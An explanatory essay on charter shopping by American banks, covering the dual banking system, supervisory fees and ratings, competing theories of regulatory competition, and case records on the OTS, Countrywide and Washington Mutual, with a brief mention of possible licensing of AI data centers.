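# Charter Shopping by Banks, and What It Implies for Licensing Compute Operators

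## How American banks choose their supervisor

Charter shopping is the practice of choosing or changing a bank's charter, the government licence under which it operates, to get a more lenient supervisor. American banks can do this because they can get a charter from either the federal government or a state, and the charter determines which agencies examine them. This arrangement is called the "dual banking system". Many other rich countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, have more consolidated systems that don't give banks this choice.

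Critics blame the American system for some of the costliest bank failures of the 2008 financial crisis, and federal agencies and Congress have since restricted switching supervisors. The same problem could arise in any industry where firms can choose their licensing authority. That could include the very large data centers that train and run AI models, if governments come to license their operation.

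### Charters and supervisors

A charter creates a bank as a legal entity. A national bank gets its charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury Department, which then examines it. A state bank gets its charter from a state banking department, which shares examination with a federal agency. That agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. *Challenges to the Dual Banking System*, a 2006 paper by the FDIC economists Blair and Kushmeider, reports that state and federal examiners generally take turns examining state banks.

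A state bank can change its federal supervisor without changing its charter, by joining or leaving the Federal Reserve System. Switching does not change who supervises the parent company, because the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies whatever charters their banks hold.

Thrifts, savings institutions that historically focused on home loans, had a parallel system. From 1989 to 2011, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) chartered and examined federal thrifts and, alongside the states, examined state-chartered savings and loan associations. The OCC took over the federal thrifts when Congress abolished the OTS.

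| Charter | Who grants it | Who examines the bank | Who charges for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| National bank | OCC | OCC | OCC |
| State bank, Federal Reserve member | State | State and Federal Reserve | State |
| State bank, non-member | State | State and FDIC | State |
| Federal thrift, 1989–2011 | OTS | OTS | OTS |
| State savings and loan, 1989–2011 | State | State and OTS | State and OTS |

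### How the choice arose

Before 1863, every chartered bank except two short-lived federal ones got its charter from a state. That year Congress, which needed money for the Civil War, created the OCC and the national charter. A national bank had to meet capital standards and buy government bonds, and in return it could issue a uniform national currency backed by those bonds.

State bankers were slow to convert to national charters. The OCC's history of the period cites their attachment to old names like the Planters and Drovers Bank, the capital requirements, the prospect of tougher federal oversight, and the loss of activities that state law allowed, such as real estate lending. So bankers were comparing supervisors on strictness from the first years of the system. In March 1865, Congress pushed them to convert by imposing a 10 percent tax on state bank notes. The number of state banks fell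 from 1,600 in 1860 to 300 by 1866.

State banks got around the tax on paper notes by encouraging customers to pay with checks. According to the OCC, state regulators and legislators helped them by easing chartering requirements, accepting more kinds of collateral and cutting examination fees, and successive Comptrollers responded by urging Congress to loosen the rules on national banks. By 1900 state banks outnumbered national ones. The OCC competes with the states to charter banks, and the Richmond Fed's magazine gives a more favorable account of state regulators. In *Shopping for Bank Regulators*, Mullin (2019) writes that the breadth and quality of state supervision improved substantially over the same decades.

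Federal supervision reached state banks in two steps. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 required national banks to join the new Federal Reserve System but let state banks choose. Few state banks joined, since membership meant a second supervisor. In 1933, after the bank failures of the Depression, Congress created the FDIC, and the vast majority of banks took its insurance. After that, hardly any bank could avoid federal oversight by choosing a state charter.

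Later laws and rules narrowed most of the remaining differences between state and national banks. Since 1980 all banks have been subject to the Federal Reserve's reserve requirements, and during the 1980s federal supervisors introduced uniform capital rules. In 1991 Congress limited state banks, with some exceptions, to activities open to national banks. Most states adopted "wild-card" statutes, which let their own banks do whatever a national bank may do. Blair and Kushmeider point to two differences that remained: state banks pay less for supervision, and national banks can disregard certain state laws.

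The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) came out of a separate crisis, in which some 721 savings and loan associations, about a fifth of the industry, failed between 1984 and 1990. Congress created the OTS in 1989 to replace their old federal supervisor.

### Who pays, and who bears the losses

The OCC receives no appropriation from Congress. In 2004 about 99 percent of its funding came from assessments, the fees that a bank pays its chartering supervisor, usually on the basis of its assets. Most state departments live on assessments as well, and so did the OTS. The Federal Reserve covers its costs from interest on the Treasury securities it holds, and the FDIC draws on its insurance funds. Neither charges state banks for examining them. (One Chicago Fed article, Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, lists the FDIC among the agencies that charge, but the FDIC's own economists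 contradict it on this point.)

A state bank thus gets a good part of its supervision free. Blair and Kushmeider compared what two hypothetical banks would have paid in 2002 under the fee schedules of the OCC, Arizona, Massachusetts, North Carolina and South Dakota. A bank with $700 million in assets would have paid the OCC $159,000 a year, or one of the states between $35,000 and $62,500. A bank with $3.5 billion in assets would have paid the OCC $569,000, or one of the states between $175,000 and $227,000. The OCC (2001) complained that this federal subsidy gave banks a financial incentive to leave the national charter.

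Thrifts show most clearly how strongly fees can influence an institution's choice of supervisor. After 1989, a state savings and loan association paid fees to both its state and the OTS. A state savings bank had much the same powers but paid only its state, because its federal supervisor, the FDIC, charged no such fee. By the end of 2004, 104 state savings and loan associations remained under the OTS, 93 percent fewer than the equivalent group in 1984. About 350 savings institutions had used a provision of the 1989 law to become state savings banks under the FDIC. In California, which offered no savings bank charter, the state-chartered share of thrifts fell from 73 percent to zero. In Illinois, which created one, it rose from 44 to 52 percent. Some institutions may also have wanted to drop a tarnished name, but Blair and Kushmeider point out that they could do that without changing charter.

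These switches affect the agencies' budgets. When Chase Manhattan took a New York charter after its merger with Chemical Bank in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2 percent of its budget, Rosen reports. In 2004 JPMorgan Chase and HSBC switched to national charters, and New York's banking department lost two banks that had supplied about 30 percent of its operating budget. The OCC, which had already lost 28 banks to state charters in 1994, responded with a series of fee cuts beginning in 1995. New York responded by charging mortgage brokers, check cashers and other firms that it licensed but had never assessed. The OCC has recently cut fees again. Its *Calendar Year 2027 Fees and Assessments Structure* lowers the main rates by 25 percent, mostly because the agency had accumulated a surplus, but also to encourage new entrants to the federal system.

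The FDIC pays a failed bank's insured depositors from a fund to which national and state banks both contribute. An agency that continues to supervise a weak bank therefore collects assessments from it while the insurance fund bears most of the risk. Some observers quoted by Mullin regard this as a major flaw in the American structure. It gives a chartering agency a motive for leniency, though the fee tables cannot show whether agencies act on it.

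### What a supervisory rating costs

Examiners summarise their findings in a confidential score, the CAMELS rating, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They mark each component and the bank as a whole from 1 to 5, where 1 means the bank gives supervisors no concern and 5 means it needs their immediate attention. In December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies agree on common examination standards, completed the first comprehensive revision of the rating in 30 years. The revision keeps the basic structure, ties the marks more closely to risks that could materially harm a bank, and takes effect only as each agency adopts it.

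The drop from a rating of 2 to 3 matters most to a bank. Supervisors regard banks rated 1 or 2 as fundamentally sound. They usually begin informal action at 3 and move to formal action, the most severe kind, at 4 or 5, according to the Federal Reserve economist Rezende's *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014). A worse rating also brings more frequent examinations and slower approval of expansion plans. A national bank rated 3 pays the OCC a 50 percent surcharge on its assessment, and one rated 4 or 5 pays double the standard assessment.

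Only a few states tied their fees to risk when Blair and Kushmeider surveyed them. Under such schedules, a downgrade to 3 widens the fee gap between the national charter and most state charters just when the bank has the most reason to want a different examiner. A manager who says the bank left the OCC to save money may be telling the truth, but the bank may also have left to escape a bad rating.

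### What a conversion requires and changes

A bank converts when it legally changes from one charter to another. A state bank that wants to become national must apply to the OCC and get its approval first. Under the federal statute, reproduced by CounselStack, shareholders with at least 51 percent of the stock must approve the change, the new name must contain the word "national", and the conversion must not violate state law. The OCC's *Termination of Federal Charter*, a booklet in its licensing manual, describes leaving a national charter as generally a business decision for the board and shareholders. A bank needs the consent of the authority it is joining but, Rezende notes, not of the one it is leaving. Since 2009, however, supervisors have been expected to turn away banks with serious enforcement actions pending.

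Fifth Third Bank of Cincinnati, for example, had $169 billion in assets, an Ohio charter and more than 1,200 branches in ten states when it applied to the OCC for a national charter on May 30, 2019. The OCC approved the conversion on September 10. *Corporate Decision #2019-01* (2019) considered only Ohio's law, not the laws of the other nine states, in determining whether state law permitted the conversion. The shareholder vote was a formality because the bank's parent company was its sole shareholder. Directors had to hold qualifying shares and adopt policies for safe operation, and the bank had to buy insurance against employee dishonesty and keep its Federal Reserve membership.

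Fifth Third's business changed very little. It kept its branches, subsidiaries and investments, and the OCC treated the national bank as a continuation of the same corporation. But a different body of law now governed it, different examiners inspected it, and its assessments went to a different agency.

### Why banks switch

Few banks switch supervisors in any one year, but switching is fairly common over decades. Rosen counted 2,298 changes of primary federal regulator between 1977 and 2003, an average of 85 a year, and a little over 10 percent of banks switched at least once. A third of the changes followed a merger. These need not reflect a search for leniency, because when banks with different supervisors merge, the combined bank keeps only one as its primary supervisor. Supervisory fees also encourage consolidation, because the fee per dollar of assets falls as a bank grows. In Blair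 and Kushmeider's example, a company with five national banks of $700 million each would have cut its yearly bill from $718,680 to $569,000 by merging them into one.

When researchers ask about other switches, managers tend to mention lower compliance costs, additional powers or easier expansion across the country. Easier expansion depends heavily on preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. A national bank with branches in ten states can follow one set of rules on many matters where a state bank may face ten. The OCC widened this advantage in January 2004 with regulations that exempted national banks from many state laws on lending and deposits, and HSBC and JPMorgan Chase took national charters later that year. Congress narrowed preemption again in 2010.

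JPMorgan's switch shows how hard it is to sort motives. The bank operated in all 50 states and had just merged with Bank One, most of whose charters were national, so it had an ordinary commercial reason to want one set of rules. The new rules also freed it from some state consumer protections, including laws against predatory lending. Switching to escape a particular state's lending law is regulatory arbitrage, which means lawfully rearranging a business so that lighter rules or supervision apply to the same activity. Charter shopping is arbitrage in which a bank seeks a more lenient supervisor. A standard example is the mortgage lender Countrywide, which moved from the OCC to the OTS in 2007. Arbitrage is legal, whereas evasion means breaking rules that still apply, as when a bank hides bad loans from its examiner or a firm takes deposits without a charter.

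Fifth Third said that converting to a national charter would streamline its operations "under one uniform set of laws and regulations" as its business became more national. That explanation fit the bank's expansion. It had bought MB Financial in Chicago that March and was planning as many as 125 new branches in the Southeast, according to American Banker's *Fifth Third seeks national bank charter to accelerate expansion*. Since the financial crisis, only about two banks a year had made the same switch, while about 25 a year had gone from national to state charters. Banking Dive reported that banks leaving the OCC typically wanted lower fees or hoped for less stringent oversight.

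Still, a bank can cite simplicity for almost any switch. Years earlier, Fifth Third had given up a national charter in Tennessee and a Michigan charter and put everything under its Ohio charter, and a spokeswoman told American Banker that this "simplifies reporting". Both statements can be true, since one charter is simpler than three and one national rulebook may be simpler than ten state ones. To check such a claim, an outsider would start with the bank's CAMELS rating before the switch, to see whether a downgrade was coming, but that rating is confidential.

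## Models of competition between supervisors

A single bank's switch rarely reveals much about its motives. Theorists instead ask how a supervisor would behave if it cared about keeping its banks, and whether those banks would be safer or riskier as a result. Since the 1970s they have disagreed about whether competition makes supervisors dangerously lenient or merely keeps them reasonable, and some doubt that supervisors compete much at all.

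### Burns and "competition in laxity"

In October 1974, soon after the two largest bank failures in the country up to then, the chairman of the Federal Reserve told the American Bankers Association that banks had grown too fast for their capital (Burns 1974, *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*). Their assets had risen by more than 15 percent a year from 1971 to 1973. Their equity and loss reserves, which absorb loan losses, had fallen from almost 9 percent of assets at the end of 1960 to about 6.5 percent at the end of 1973. Supervisors had not kept up, and Burns was inclined to think that the most serious obstacle to improvement was the division of supervision among agencies.

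He thought that division fostered "competition in laxity", in which supervisors relax their standards to attract or keep the firms they oversee. The phrase was already in use. He called the competition subtle and said agencies sometimes relaxed constraints and sometimes delayed corrective measures. He saw no need to explain to bankers that agencies could be played off against one another.

Burns conceded that this rivalry might once have been useful, when it loosened overcautious restrictions dating from the Great Depression. He acknowledged the fear of centralized authority, but replied that checks and balances did not require banks to "be free to choose their regulators". He doubted that better coordination would be enough and expected a substantial reorganization to be necessary.

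Burns was well placed to know, but his speech contains no evidence that an outsider could check. He named no bank that had won lenient treatment and no agency that had given it, and he did not connect the two big failures to switching. He also led one of the competing agencies, which by the late 1970s was losing member banks at a record rate. His argument is still used at the Federal Reserve, where Governor Michael Barr warned in a June 2026 speech that weaker American capital requirements could start a "race to the bottom" among governments, each lowering its standards because others had (Federal Reserve, 2026).

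### Scott's case for rivalry

Kenneth Scott, a Stanford law professor, quoted Burns's speech and disagreed with it. In *The Dual Banking System* (1977), he treated supervisors as something like firms that sell competing brands of regulation and care about market share. Banks are free to leave, so an agency that imposes pointless burdens will lose some of them, and the fear of losing more pushes every agency to give banks wider powers and fewer restrictions on making a profit. Earlier defenders of the dual system had called the second charter an escape valve from arbitrary supervision.

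By contrast, Scott expected agencies to leave the rules that protect depositors, such as capital requirements and lending limits, unchanged. An agency that tightened them alone would lose banks, and one that loosened them alone would take the blame if banks then failed. This forecast is less alarming than Burns's, but a fixed standard can become too weak when banks change, which is the kind of drift Burns was complaining about.

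Scott's main example was James Saxon, the Comptroller of the Currency from 1961 to 1966, who made national charters much easier to get. New national banks opened and a number of state banks converted. Scott argued that such a shift ends before one system disappears, because the banks with the most to gain move, the other agencies respond, and conversions settle down. He admitted that Saxon was unusual, since agencies generally reacted more strongly to losing banks they already supervised than to the chance of attracting new ones. This matters for safety because a supervisor that mainly fears losing banks has the most reason to be lenient with one that threatens to leave.

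### Butler and Macey's case that the competition is a myth

*The Myth of Competition in the Dual Banking System* (Butler and Macey, 1988) argues that the competition both sides were debating barely existed. It notes that a business corporation could incorporate in any state, wherever its headquarters were, while a bank could choose only between a national charter and one from its home state. Converting was also slower and harder than reincorporating, and a bank could lose influence by doing it, because a large state bank might become a mid-sized national one.

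They argued that federal law had removed most of the choice banks had left. Before 1980, state banks outside the Federal Reserve System were exempt from its reserve requirements, which made members keep part of their deposits as cash or in accounts that paid no interest. When members left in large numbers, Scott's theory implied that the requirements would fall, but Congress instead extended them to the exempt banks. In 1987 it similarly extended the ban on affiliation with securities firms to state banks outside the System, after those banks had begun to take an interest in the securities business. Nearly every bank also needed federal deposit insurance, which came with uniform conditions.

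Butler and Macey thought that even the laws designed to keep the two charters equal weakened competition. Wild-card statutes gave national banks less reason to lobby Congress for new powers, because state banks would get them too. National banks, in turn, had to follow state law on branching. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against a Florida national bank that, with the Comptroller's permission, collected deposits by armored car and at a shopping center. Florida prohibited branches, and the Court held that these services counted as branches. The ruling protected state banks from a rival but took away a service that customers found convenient.

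Scott had compared the agencies to competing cartels whose agreements regularly break down. Butler and Macey replied that this cartel should last, because each state had only two sellers of charters, each could read the other's rules, and Congress could punish a state that undercut the federal system. They likened the agencies to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by undercutting the other once but both do better over time if neither does. On this view, the agencies cooperated to limit the number of new banks, and the existing banks in return gave them political support.

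Butler and Macey's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than their title. Member banks left the Federal Reserve in the 1970s because state supervision was cheaper, so the competition was real until Congress ended it. Butler and Macey also acknowledged that states had sometimes pushed federal regulators into liberal reforms, as with NOW accounts, which pay interest and let customers write checks. Rosen's count of switches shows that banks could readily change supervisors. In 1994 Congress lifted most of the limits on interstate branching that had divided the country into separate markets.

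A larger gap is that Butler and Macey wrote mostly about written rules. Rosen (2001) emphasizes in *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* that bank supervision also depends on judgment. Examiners decide whether a bank has set aside enough for bad loans and what CAMELS rating it deserves, so two agencies can apply identical rules and still treat the same bank differently. Burns described two kinds of laxity, relaxing constraints and delaying corrective measures. Uniform federal law restricts the first but does much less to stop the second.

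### When competition helps and when it harms

Butler and Macey list four conditions under which competition between governments should produce good law. Firms must be able to move cheaply, governments must be free to adopt any laws they like, all the consequences of a government's laws must fall within its own territory, and lawmakers must respond when they lose population, market share or revenue because of bad laws.

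Deposit insurance violates the condition about consequences. If a state lets its banks take more risk, local borrowers get more loans, depositors may get higher interest, and shareholders may earn more. If the banks then fail, the national insurance fund pays. Butler and Macey therefore agreed with Burns about what real competition would do, at least while every bank paid the same rate for insurance regardless of risk. They cited Jim Wright of Texas, the Speaker of the House, who intervened in 1987 to stop federal authorities from closing insolvent savings and loan associations in his state. Texas benefited from keeping them open, while the whole country shared the cost.

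In *Competition Among Bank Regulators* (2002), John Weinberg, an economist at the Richmond Fed, built a formal model of supervisors competing for banks. The banks choose how risky their investments will be, and the supervisors use examinations to monitor those choices. In the model, the outcome depends on which costs a supervisor's budget has to cover.

Suppose first that it has to cover only examinations. The argument then runs as follows:

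1. A bank's owners keep the profits if a risky investment succeeds, while the insurer bears much of the loss if it fails. Insured depositors have little reason to watch the bank, so examiners have to.
2. Thorough examinations cost the supervisor money and stop the bank from making some investments it would like to make.
3. A supervisor that examines less thoroughly can charge less and give the bank more freedom. The bank prefers it on both counts.
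4. The extra failures that result do not appear in that supervisor's budget, so nothing offsets its advantage.
5. The thorough supervisor must loosen up or lose banks, and its rival then has a reason to loosen further.

Mullin quotes Weinberg's conclusion that this competition for turf "leads to a 'race to the bottom.'" If each supervisor instead bears the full costs and benefits of both supervising and insuring its own banks, a lenient supervisor still saves money on examinations, but it pays more when banks fail and has to recover that money from the banks it supervises. Banks then gain from leniency only if it is worth more to them than the losses it causes. Weinberg found that competition can lead to an efficient outcome under these conditions, so competition alone does not drive standards down.

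The American system is closer to the harmful version, because the agencies that charter banks don't bear the losses when those banks fail. Changing that would be difficult. Mullin notes that if each state insured its own banks, depositors might not trust fifty state funds as they trust the FDIC. In *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, Henderson and Tung (2012) instead proposed giving individual examiners a financial stake, with rewards for avoiding bank failures and an auction to decide who supervises which bank.

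Risk-based insurance premiums are another partial remedy. Butler and Macey wanted capital markets to help price each bank's risk, because they doubted that government officials could. In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to charge riskier banks more. But the FDIC judges risk partly by CAMELS ratings, so a lenient examiner can lower a bank's premium as well as its other costs.

Agur's later model, in *Regulatory Competition and Bank Risk Taking*, adds funding from other banks. Its regulators also compete to supervise more banks. When their ability to monitor declines, bank risk rises gradually, and then a crisis suddenly breaks out in the interbank lending market. Agur estimates that regulatory reform could halve bank default rates. He gets this figure by calibrating the model, which means choosing values that make it resemble the real world. It therefore shows that the effect could be large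 but doesn't measure how large it has been.

### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a bank pays its strict supervisor $3 million a year in fees, and examining the bank costs that supervisor $1 million. A lenient rival charges the same fee and has the same costs. Lenient supervision would save the bank $4 million a year, and switching would cost it $1 million once, so the bank would gain $3 million in the first year by leaving.

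The strict supervisor earns a $2 million surplus from this bank and would like to keep the bank, but it can do so only by relaxing its standards. Even if it cut its fee to the $1 million that examinations cost, the bank would save $2 million, which is less than it would gain by leaving.

Whether this is good or bad depends on how much leniency adds to the insurer's expected losses, which neither the bank nor the supervisor has to consider. If leniency adds $10 million a year, the bank gains $4 million and the insurer loses $10 million, which leaves society $6 million worse off. If it adds only $1 million, the strict supervisor was mostly imposing red tape, and society gains $3 million. Neither total includes the fee, because it only moves money from the bank to a supervisor. If the bank actually switches, rather than winning leniency by threatening to, society also bears the $1 million switching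 cost in the first year.

| Arrangement | Leniency adds $10m a year to losses | Leniency adds $1m a year to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival supervisors, insurer bears losses | Bank gets leniency; society loses $6m a year | Bank gets leniency; society gains $3m a year |
| Rival supervisors, each bears losses on its own banks | Leniency costs the bank $10m more in fees, so it stays under strict supervision | Leniency costs the bank $1m more in fees, so it accepts; society gains $3m a year |
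| Single strict supervisor | Society avoids the $6m loss | Society misses the $3m gain |

In the first row, the bank and its supervisors behave the same way in both columns. An observer who sees banks switch or supervisors relax therefore cannot tell whether competition is doing harm without knowing what happens to losses.

Burns's conclusion requires a large increase in losses that somebody else pays for. Scott's requires a small increase, or enough fear of blame to stop supervisors from loosening safety rules. Butler and Macey in effect dispute the $4 million, because if federal law makes the two supervisors nearly identical, leniency saves the bank very little and gives it no reason to move. Both the harm and the benefit also depend on cheap switching, so a rule that made switching very expensive would prevent both the $6 million loss and the $3 million gain. One lenient agency is enough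 to cause the harm if banks can easily switch to it, even if other supervisors are not greedy for fees.

### The parallel dispute over incorporation

Lawyers were having a similar argument about companies. An American company can incorporate in any state, and many of the largest choose Delaware, which earns a relatively high proportion of its revenue from company charters. In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had led a race to the bottom by offering managers laws that gave shareholders too little protection. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies governed by bad laws. Managers who chose such laws would have more trouble raising money and be more likely to lose their companies to a takeover, so they had a reason to choose laws that investors liked.

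Rosen reviews mixed evidence. When companies moved their incorporation to another state, their share prices rose slightly or showed no significant reaction, which suggests that shareholders were not harmed. But share prices fell when states passed laws that helped companies avoid hostile takeovers. Rosen thinks states seem to favor managers, because managers decide where a company incorporates. Whether that is good for the public depends on how closely managers' interests match those of shareholders.

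Winter's defense of competition for corporate charters, such as Delaware's, is weaker when applied to banks. Shareholders who dislike the law of the state where a company is incorporated can pay less for its stock, but insured depositors have little reason to demand a higher interest rate from a bank with a lenient supervisor. Bank shareholders may even welcome the leniency, since they share in the profits of risky lending and the deposit insurer bears much of the loss.

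### What a single supervisor would do worse

Burns's worry is a reason to have fewer supervisors, perhaps only one. With a single agency, banks would have no other domestic supervisor to switch to. The GAO (1977), which audits the government for Congress, listed more effective handling of failing banks, more uniform treatment and clearer accountability among the arguments for consolidation. Pellerin, Walter and Wescott (2009), in *The Consolidation of Financial Market Regulation*, added that a consolidated regulator would be better suited to large financial groups that combine several kinds of business.

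They also described the drawbacks of a single supervisor. It may be too cautious, because the public blames it when a bank fails but rarely notices the sound loans that a bank never made. In the example, it would have little reason to cut the red tape that costs society $3 million a year. With no rival, it might also charge too much. It could keep collecting $3 million for an examination that costs $1 million, or let the cost rise to match the fee.

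Mistakes are also harder to notice when a regulator has no rival, because outsiders can't compare how two agencies treat similar banks. Butler and Macey expected a monopoly regulator to respond slowly to new technology and to have no incentive to let in new banks, though they thought it would probably restrain risk slightly better. They therefore preferred competition among states with properly priced insurance, but admitted that the banks and officials who benefited from the existing system were unlikely to allow it.

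The 2008 crisis provided some evidence about single supervisors, but people used it carelessly. Brookings' *What Does International Experience Tell Us About Regulatory Consolidation?* recounts that American agency heads told senators that having several regulators could not have caused the crisis, because countries with consolidated regulation had suffered too. The prominent example was the United Kingdom, where the Financial Services Authority had sole charge of regulation. The British case shows that a country can have a banking crisis without competing supervisors, but not that competition was harmless in the United States. Canada's consolidated system came through relatively well. The law professor Arthur Wilmarth told Mullin that the American system at least had state officials who warned in the 2000s that something was wrong.

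### What each theory predicts

Rosen turned these arguments into predictions about banks that switch supervisors. In one of his theories, an examiner might want a "quiet life", with as little work and career risk as possible, and so discourage banks from changing their business even when the change is sensible. A bank might then switch to escape an obstructive examiner rather than to find a lax one.

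| Explanation for switching | What should happen at the bank |
|---|---|
| Lower costs | Return rises; loans and risk stay about the same |
| Finding a supervisor that suits its business | Return improves for the risk taken; the pattern depends on the agency it joins |
| Race to the bottom | Risk rises but return does not |
| Escaping an examiner who wants a quiet life | The bank is changing its portfolio, toward more or less risk, and its return for that risk improves |
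| Escaping an overcautious supervisor | Risk and return both rise |
| Managers gambling to keep their jobs | Risk rises but performance does not improve |

A race to the bottom and gambling by managers produce almost the same evidence. A manager whose bank is in decline may take bad risks in the hope of a lucky result. The current examiner has visited the bank repeatedly and may recognize this, while a new examiner might not, so the manager has a reason to switch even if no agency offers leniency. Rosen suggested separating the two explanations by period. Banking was in decline in the 1980s and healthier in the 1990s, so if desperate managers were responsible, the pattern should appear in the earlier years and fade later. He conceded that a race to the bottom confined to the 1980s would look the same.

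## Case records: the Office of Thrift Supervision and banks that switched under pressure

Rosen's explanations for switching depend on things outsiders normally cannot see, such as what rating a bank expected and what its managers hoped to get from a new supervisor. Some of this information became public after the bank failures of 2008 and 2009. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum, the law requires the responsible agency's inspector general, an independent auditor within the government, to review how the agency supervised the bank. A Senate subcommittee and a national commission also collected emails, draft orders and internal memos. These records show that at least one large lender expected an easier supervisor when it switched, and that supervisors were often slow to act against the banks they knew best. There is weaker evidence that fees or the fear of losing a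 bank caused the delay.

### The OTS and its largest thrifts

The OTS depended on fees from the thrifts it supervised, and in 2006 two of the largest were leaving. Citigroup was moving $174 billion from two of its thrifts to a national bank, and Capital One was doing the same with most of its retail banking assets, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006).

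After John Reich became director, the OTS also began recruiting firms through what the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) called an "outreach effort" to promote the benefits of OTS regulation. *All In*, a chapter of the FCIC's final report, describes Countrywide as one of the firms that heard this pitch. Citing a Washington Post investigation published in November 2008, UPI (2008) reported that the OTS competed with other regulators for the largest firms, and that the government had by then seized three of the largest it supervised: IndyMac, Washington Mutual and Downey Savings.

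According to ProPublica's summary of the Post's findings, the OTS called the institutions it oversaw "customers" and wanted them to have wide freedom from regulatory intrusion. In a 2003 photograph, Reich's predecessor, James Gilleran, poses with a chainsaw beside banking industry representatives. The head of the FDIC is also in the picture, although the FDIC charged no examination fees and issued no charters. Enthusiasm for deregulation was widespread in those years, so fees alone cannot explain it. *Neglect and Inaction*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, blamed fees more directly, arguing that both the OTS and the OCC avoided actions that might drive a bank and its fees to another charter. That is a claim about motives, which are hard to document, and the Countrywide and Washington Mutual records come closest to doing so.

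### Countrywide's move to the OTS

Countrywide Financial was a California mortgage lender with $195 billion in assets. It had acquired a national bank charter in 2001 by buying a small bank in the Washington area. On November 9, 2006, it confirmed plans to give up that charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a federal thrift charter. It applied in December, and the OTS approved the application in the week of March 8, 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007).

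Countrywide said it switched to simplify its supervision. The OCC supervised its bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent company, whereas the OTS would supervise both. Countrywide also said that the OTS's focus on housing suited its business. All of this was true, but as with Fifth Third, the company may have had other reasons too.

People in the industry gave American Banker two other reasons for switching to the OTS. The first was that the OTS had firmer legal standing than the OCC to preempt state laws, and the OCC was about to defend its own powers before the Supreme Court. The second was that the industry expected the OTS to be less strict than the other federal agencies in applying their joint guidance of September 2006 on unusual mortgages with low initial payments. A thrift executive called the OTS "a little more relaxed". The lead lobbyist for a thrift trade group said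 instead that it understood mortgage lending better.

An internal Countrywide briefing paper obtained by the FCIC described the OTS's regulation of holding companies as "not as intrusive" as the Federal Reserve's and said the agency rarely conducted extensive on-site examinations of them. It also said the OTS was generally considered the less sophisticated regulator. The OCC's top examiner at Countrywide told the commission that chief executive Angelo Mozilo and president David Sambol thought the OCC's position on property appraisals would be "killing the business".

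Much of the discussion concerned option adjustable-rate mortgages (option ARMs), which let a borrower choose a monthly payment too small to cover the interest, so that the debt grows. Mozilo wrote to his executive team that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by these loans while the OTS was not. Because the loans were a major part of the company's volume and profit, he feared the Federal Reserve might force a decision sooner than he would like. His chief risk officer, John McMurray, replied that the OTS appeared more familiar and more comfortable with the loans.

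This is the best documentary evidence of charter shopping in the crisis, because it records what the executives expected before they moved. It also supports a milder reading, since McMurray's word "familiar" fits Rosen's explanation that banks look for a supervisor that suits their business, and a specialist agency may be comfortable with a loan because it understands it. But Mozilo wanted to know which agency would let Countrywide keep making option ARMs, not which one understood them best.

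Whether the OTS was in fact more lenient is less certain. Scott Polakoff, its deputy director, said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment. But the accounting for modified loans did differ after the switch. Under the OCC and the Federal Reserve, Countrywide had to take an immediate charge against earnings when it eased the terms of an existing loan. Under the OTS, it could avoid the charge by showing that the collateral was still strong, HousingWire reported. Countrywide eased the terms of about 2,000 loans that June, roughly double the monthly level of a year earlier. That increase does not measure the effect of the accounting rule, because borrowers were also having more trouble paying by then, but it does indicate how much the rule was worth to Countrywide.

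The switch cannot explain how Countrywide became so exposed. Mozilo's email shows that option ARMs were already central to the business while the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised it. At most, the OTS could have let the company keep making them for longer, and the market froze within months of the approval.

The FCIC also found that OTS opposition had helped delay the joint mortgage guidance by almost a year. Susan Bies, then a Federal Reserve governor, recalled a worry inside the agency that tightening standards for the banks it regulated might give an advantage to mortgage lenders outside its reach. This is close to Burns's account of laxity. An agency holds back because others might not follow, even if no bank has threatened to leave.

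### Washington Mutual and the cost of losing one thrift

Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle thrift, stayed under the OTS throughout the years that investigators examined. Its record bears on how a supervisor treats a firm whose fees it would struggle to replace, rather than on switching. WaMu was the largest institution the OTS supervised, with about $300 billion in assets. Senator Levin, who chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated it, put its share of the OTS budget at 12 to 15 percent in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010). Thorson, the Treasury's inspector general, told the same hearing that WaMu had supplied as much as 15 percent of the agency's revenue from 2003 through 2008 (*Statement of the Honorable Eric M. Thorson*, 2010).

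In 2007 Reich emailed his staff that WaMu's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, wanted to have lunch. "He's my largest constituent," Reich wrote. Levin read the email as proof that the OTS had forgotten whom it worked for. The email is strong evidence of Reich's attitude toward WaMu, but it does not mention fees or the possibility that WaMu might leave. Levin said only that the fees "may" partly explain the agency's reluctance to act.

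The agency devoted substantial staff time to WaMu, spending 17,285 hours examining the thrift in 2003 and more than 31,000 in 2007, the equivalent of over 15 full-time staff. Between 2003 and 2007 its examiners made 545 findings. The examiners criticised how WaMu judged whether borrowers could repay, its reliance on incomes that borrowers stated without proof, and its control over the outside brokers who arranged many of its loans. In 2007, WaMu had 14 employees overseeing more than 34,000 brokers.

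The OTS failed to make WaMu fix the problems it had found. It relied largely on WaMu's own computer system to track whether the thrift had dealt with each finding, and Thorson's staff could not tell from that system whether a number of the findings had ever been resolved. From 2003 to 2006, 18 percent of the more serious findings, those addressed to WaMu's board, repeated earlier ones. The OTS still gave WaMu a CAMELS rating of 2 every year from 2001 to 2007. Thorson found this difficult to understand, since a 2 requires satisfactory risk management.

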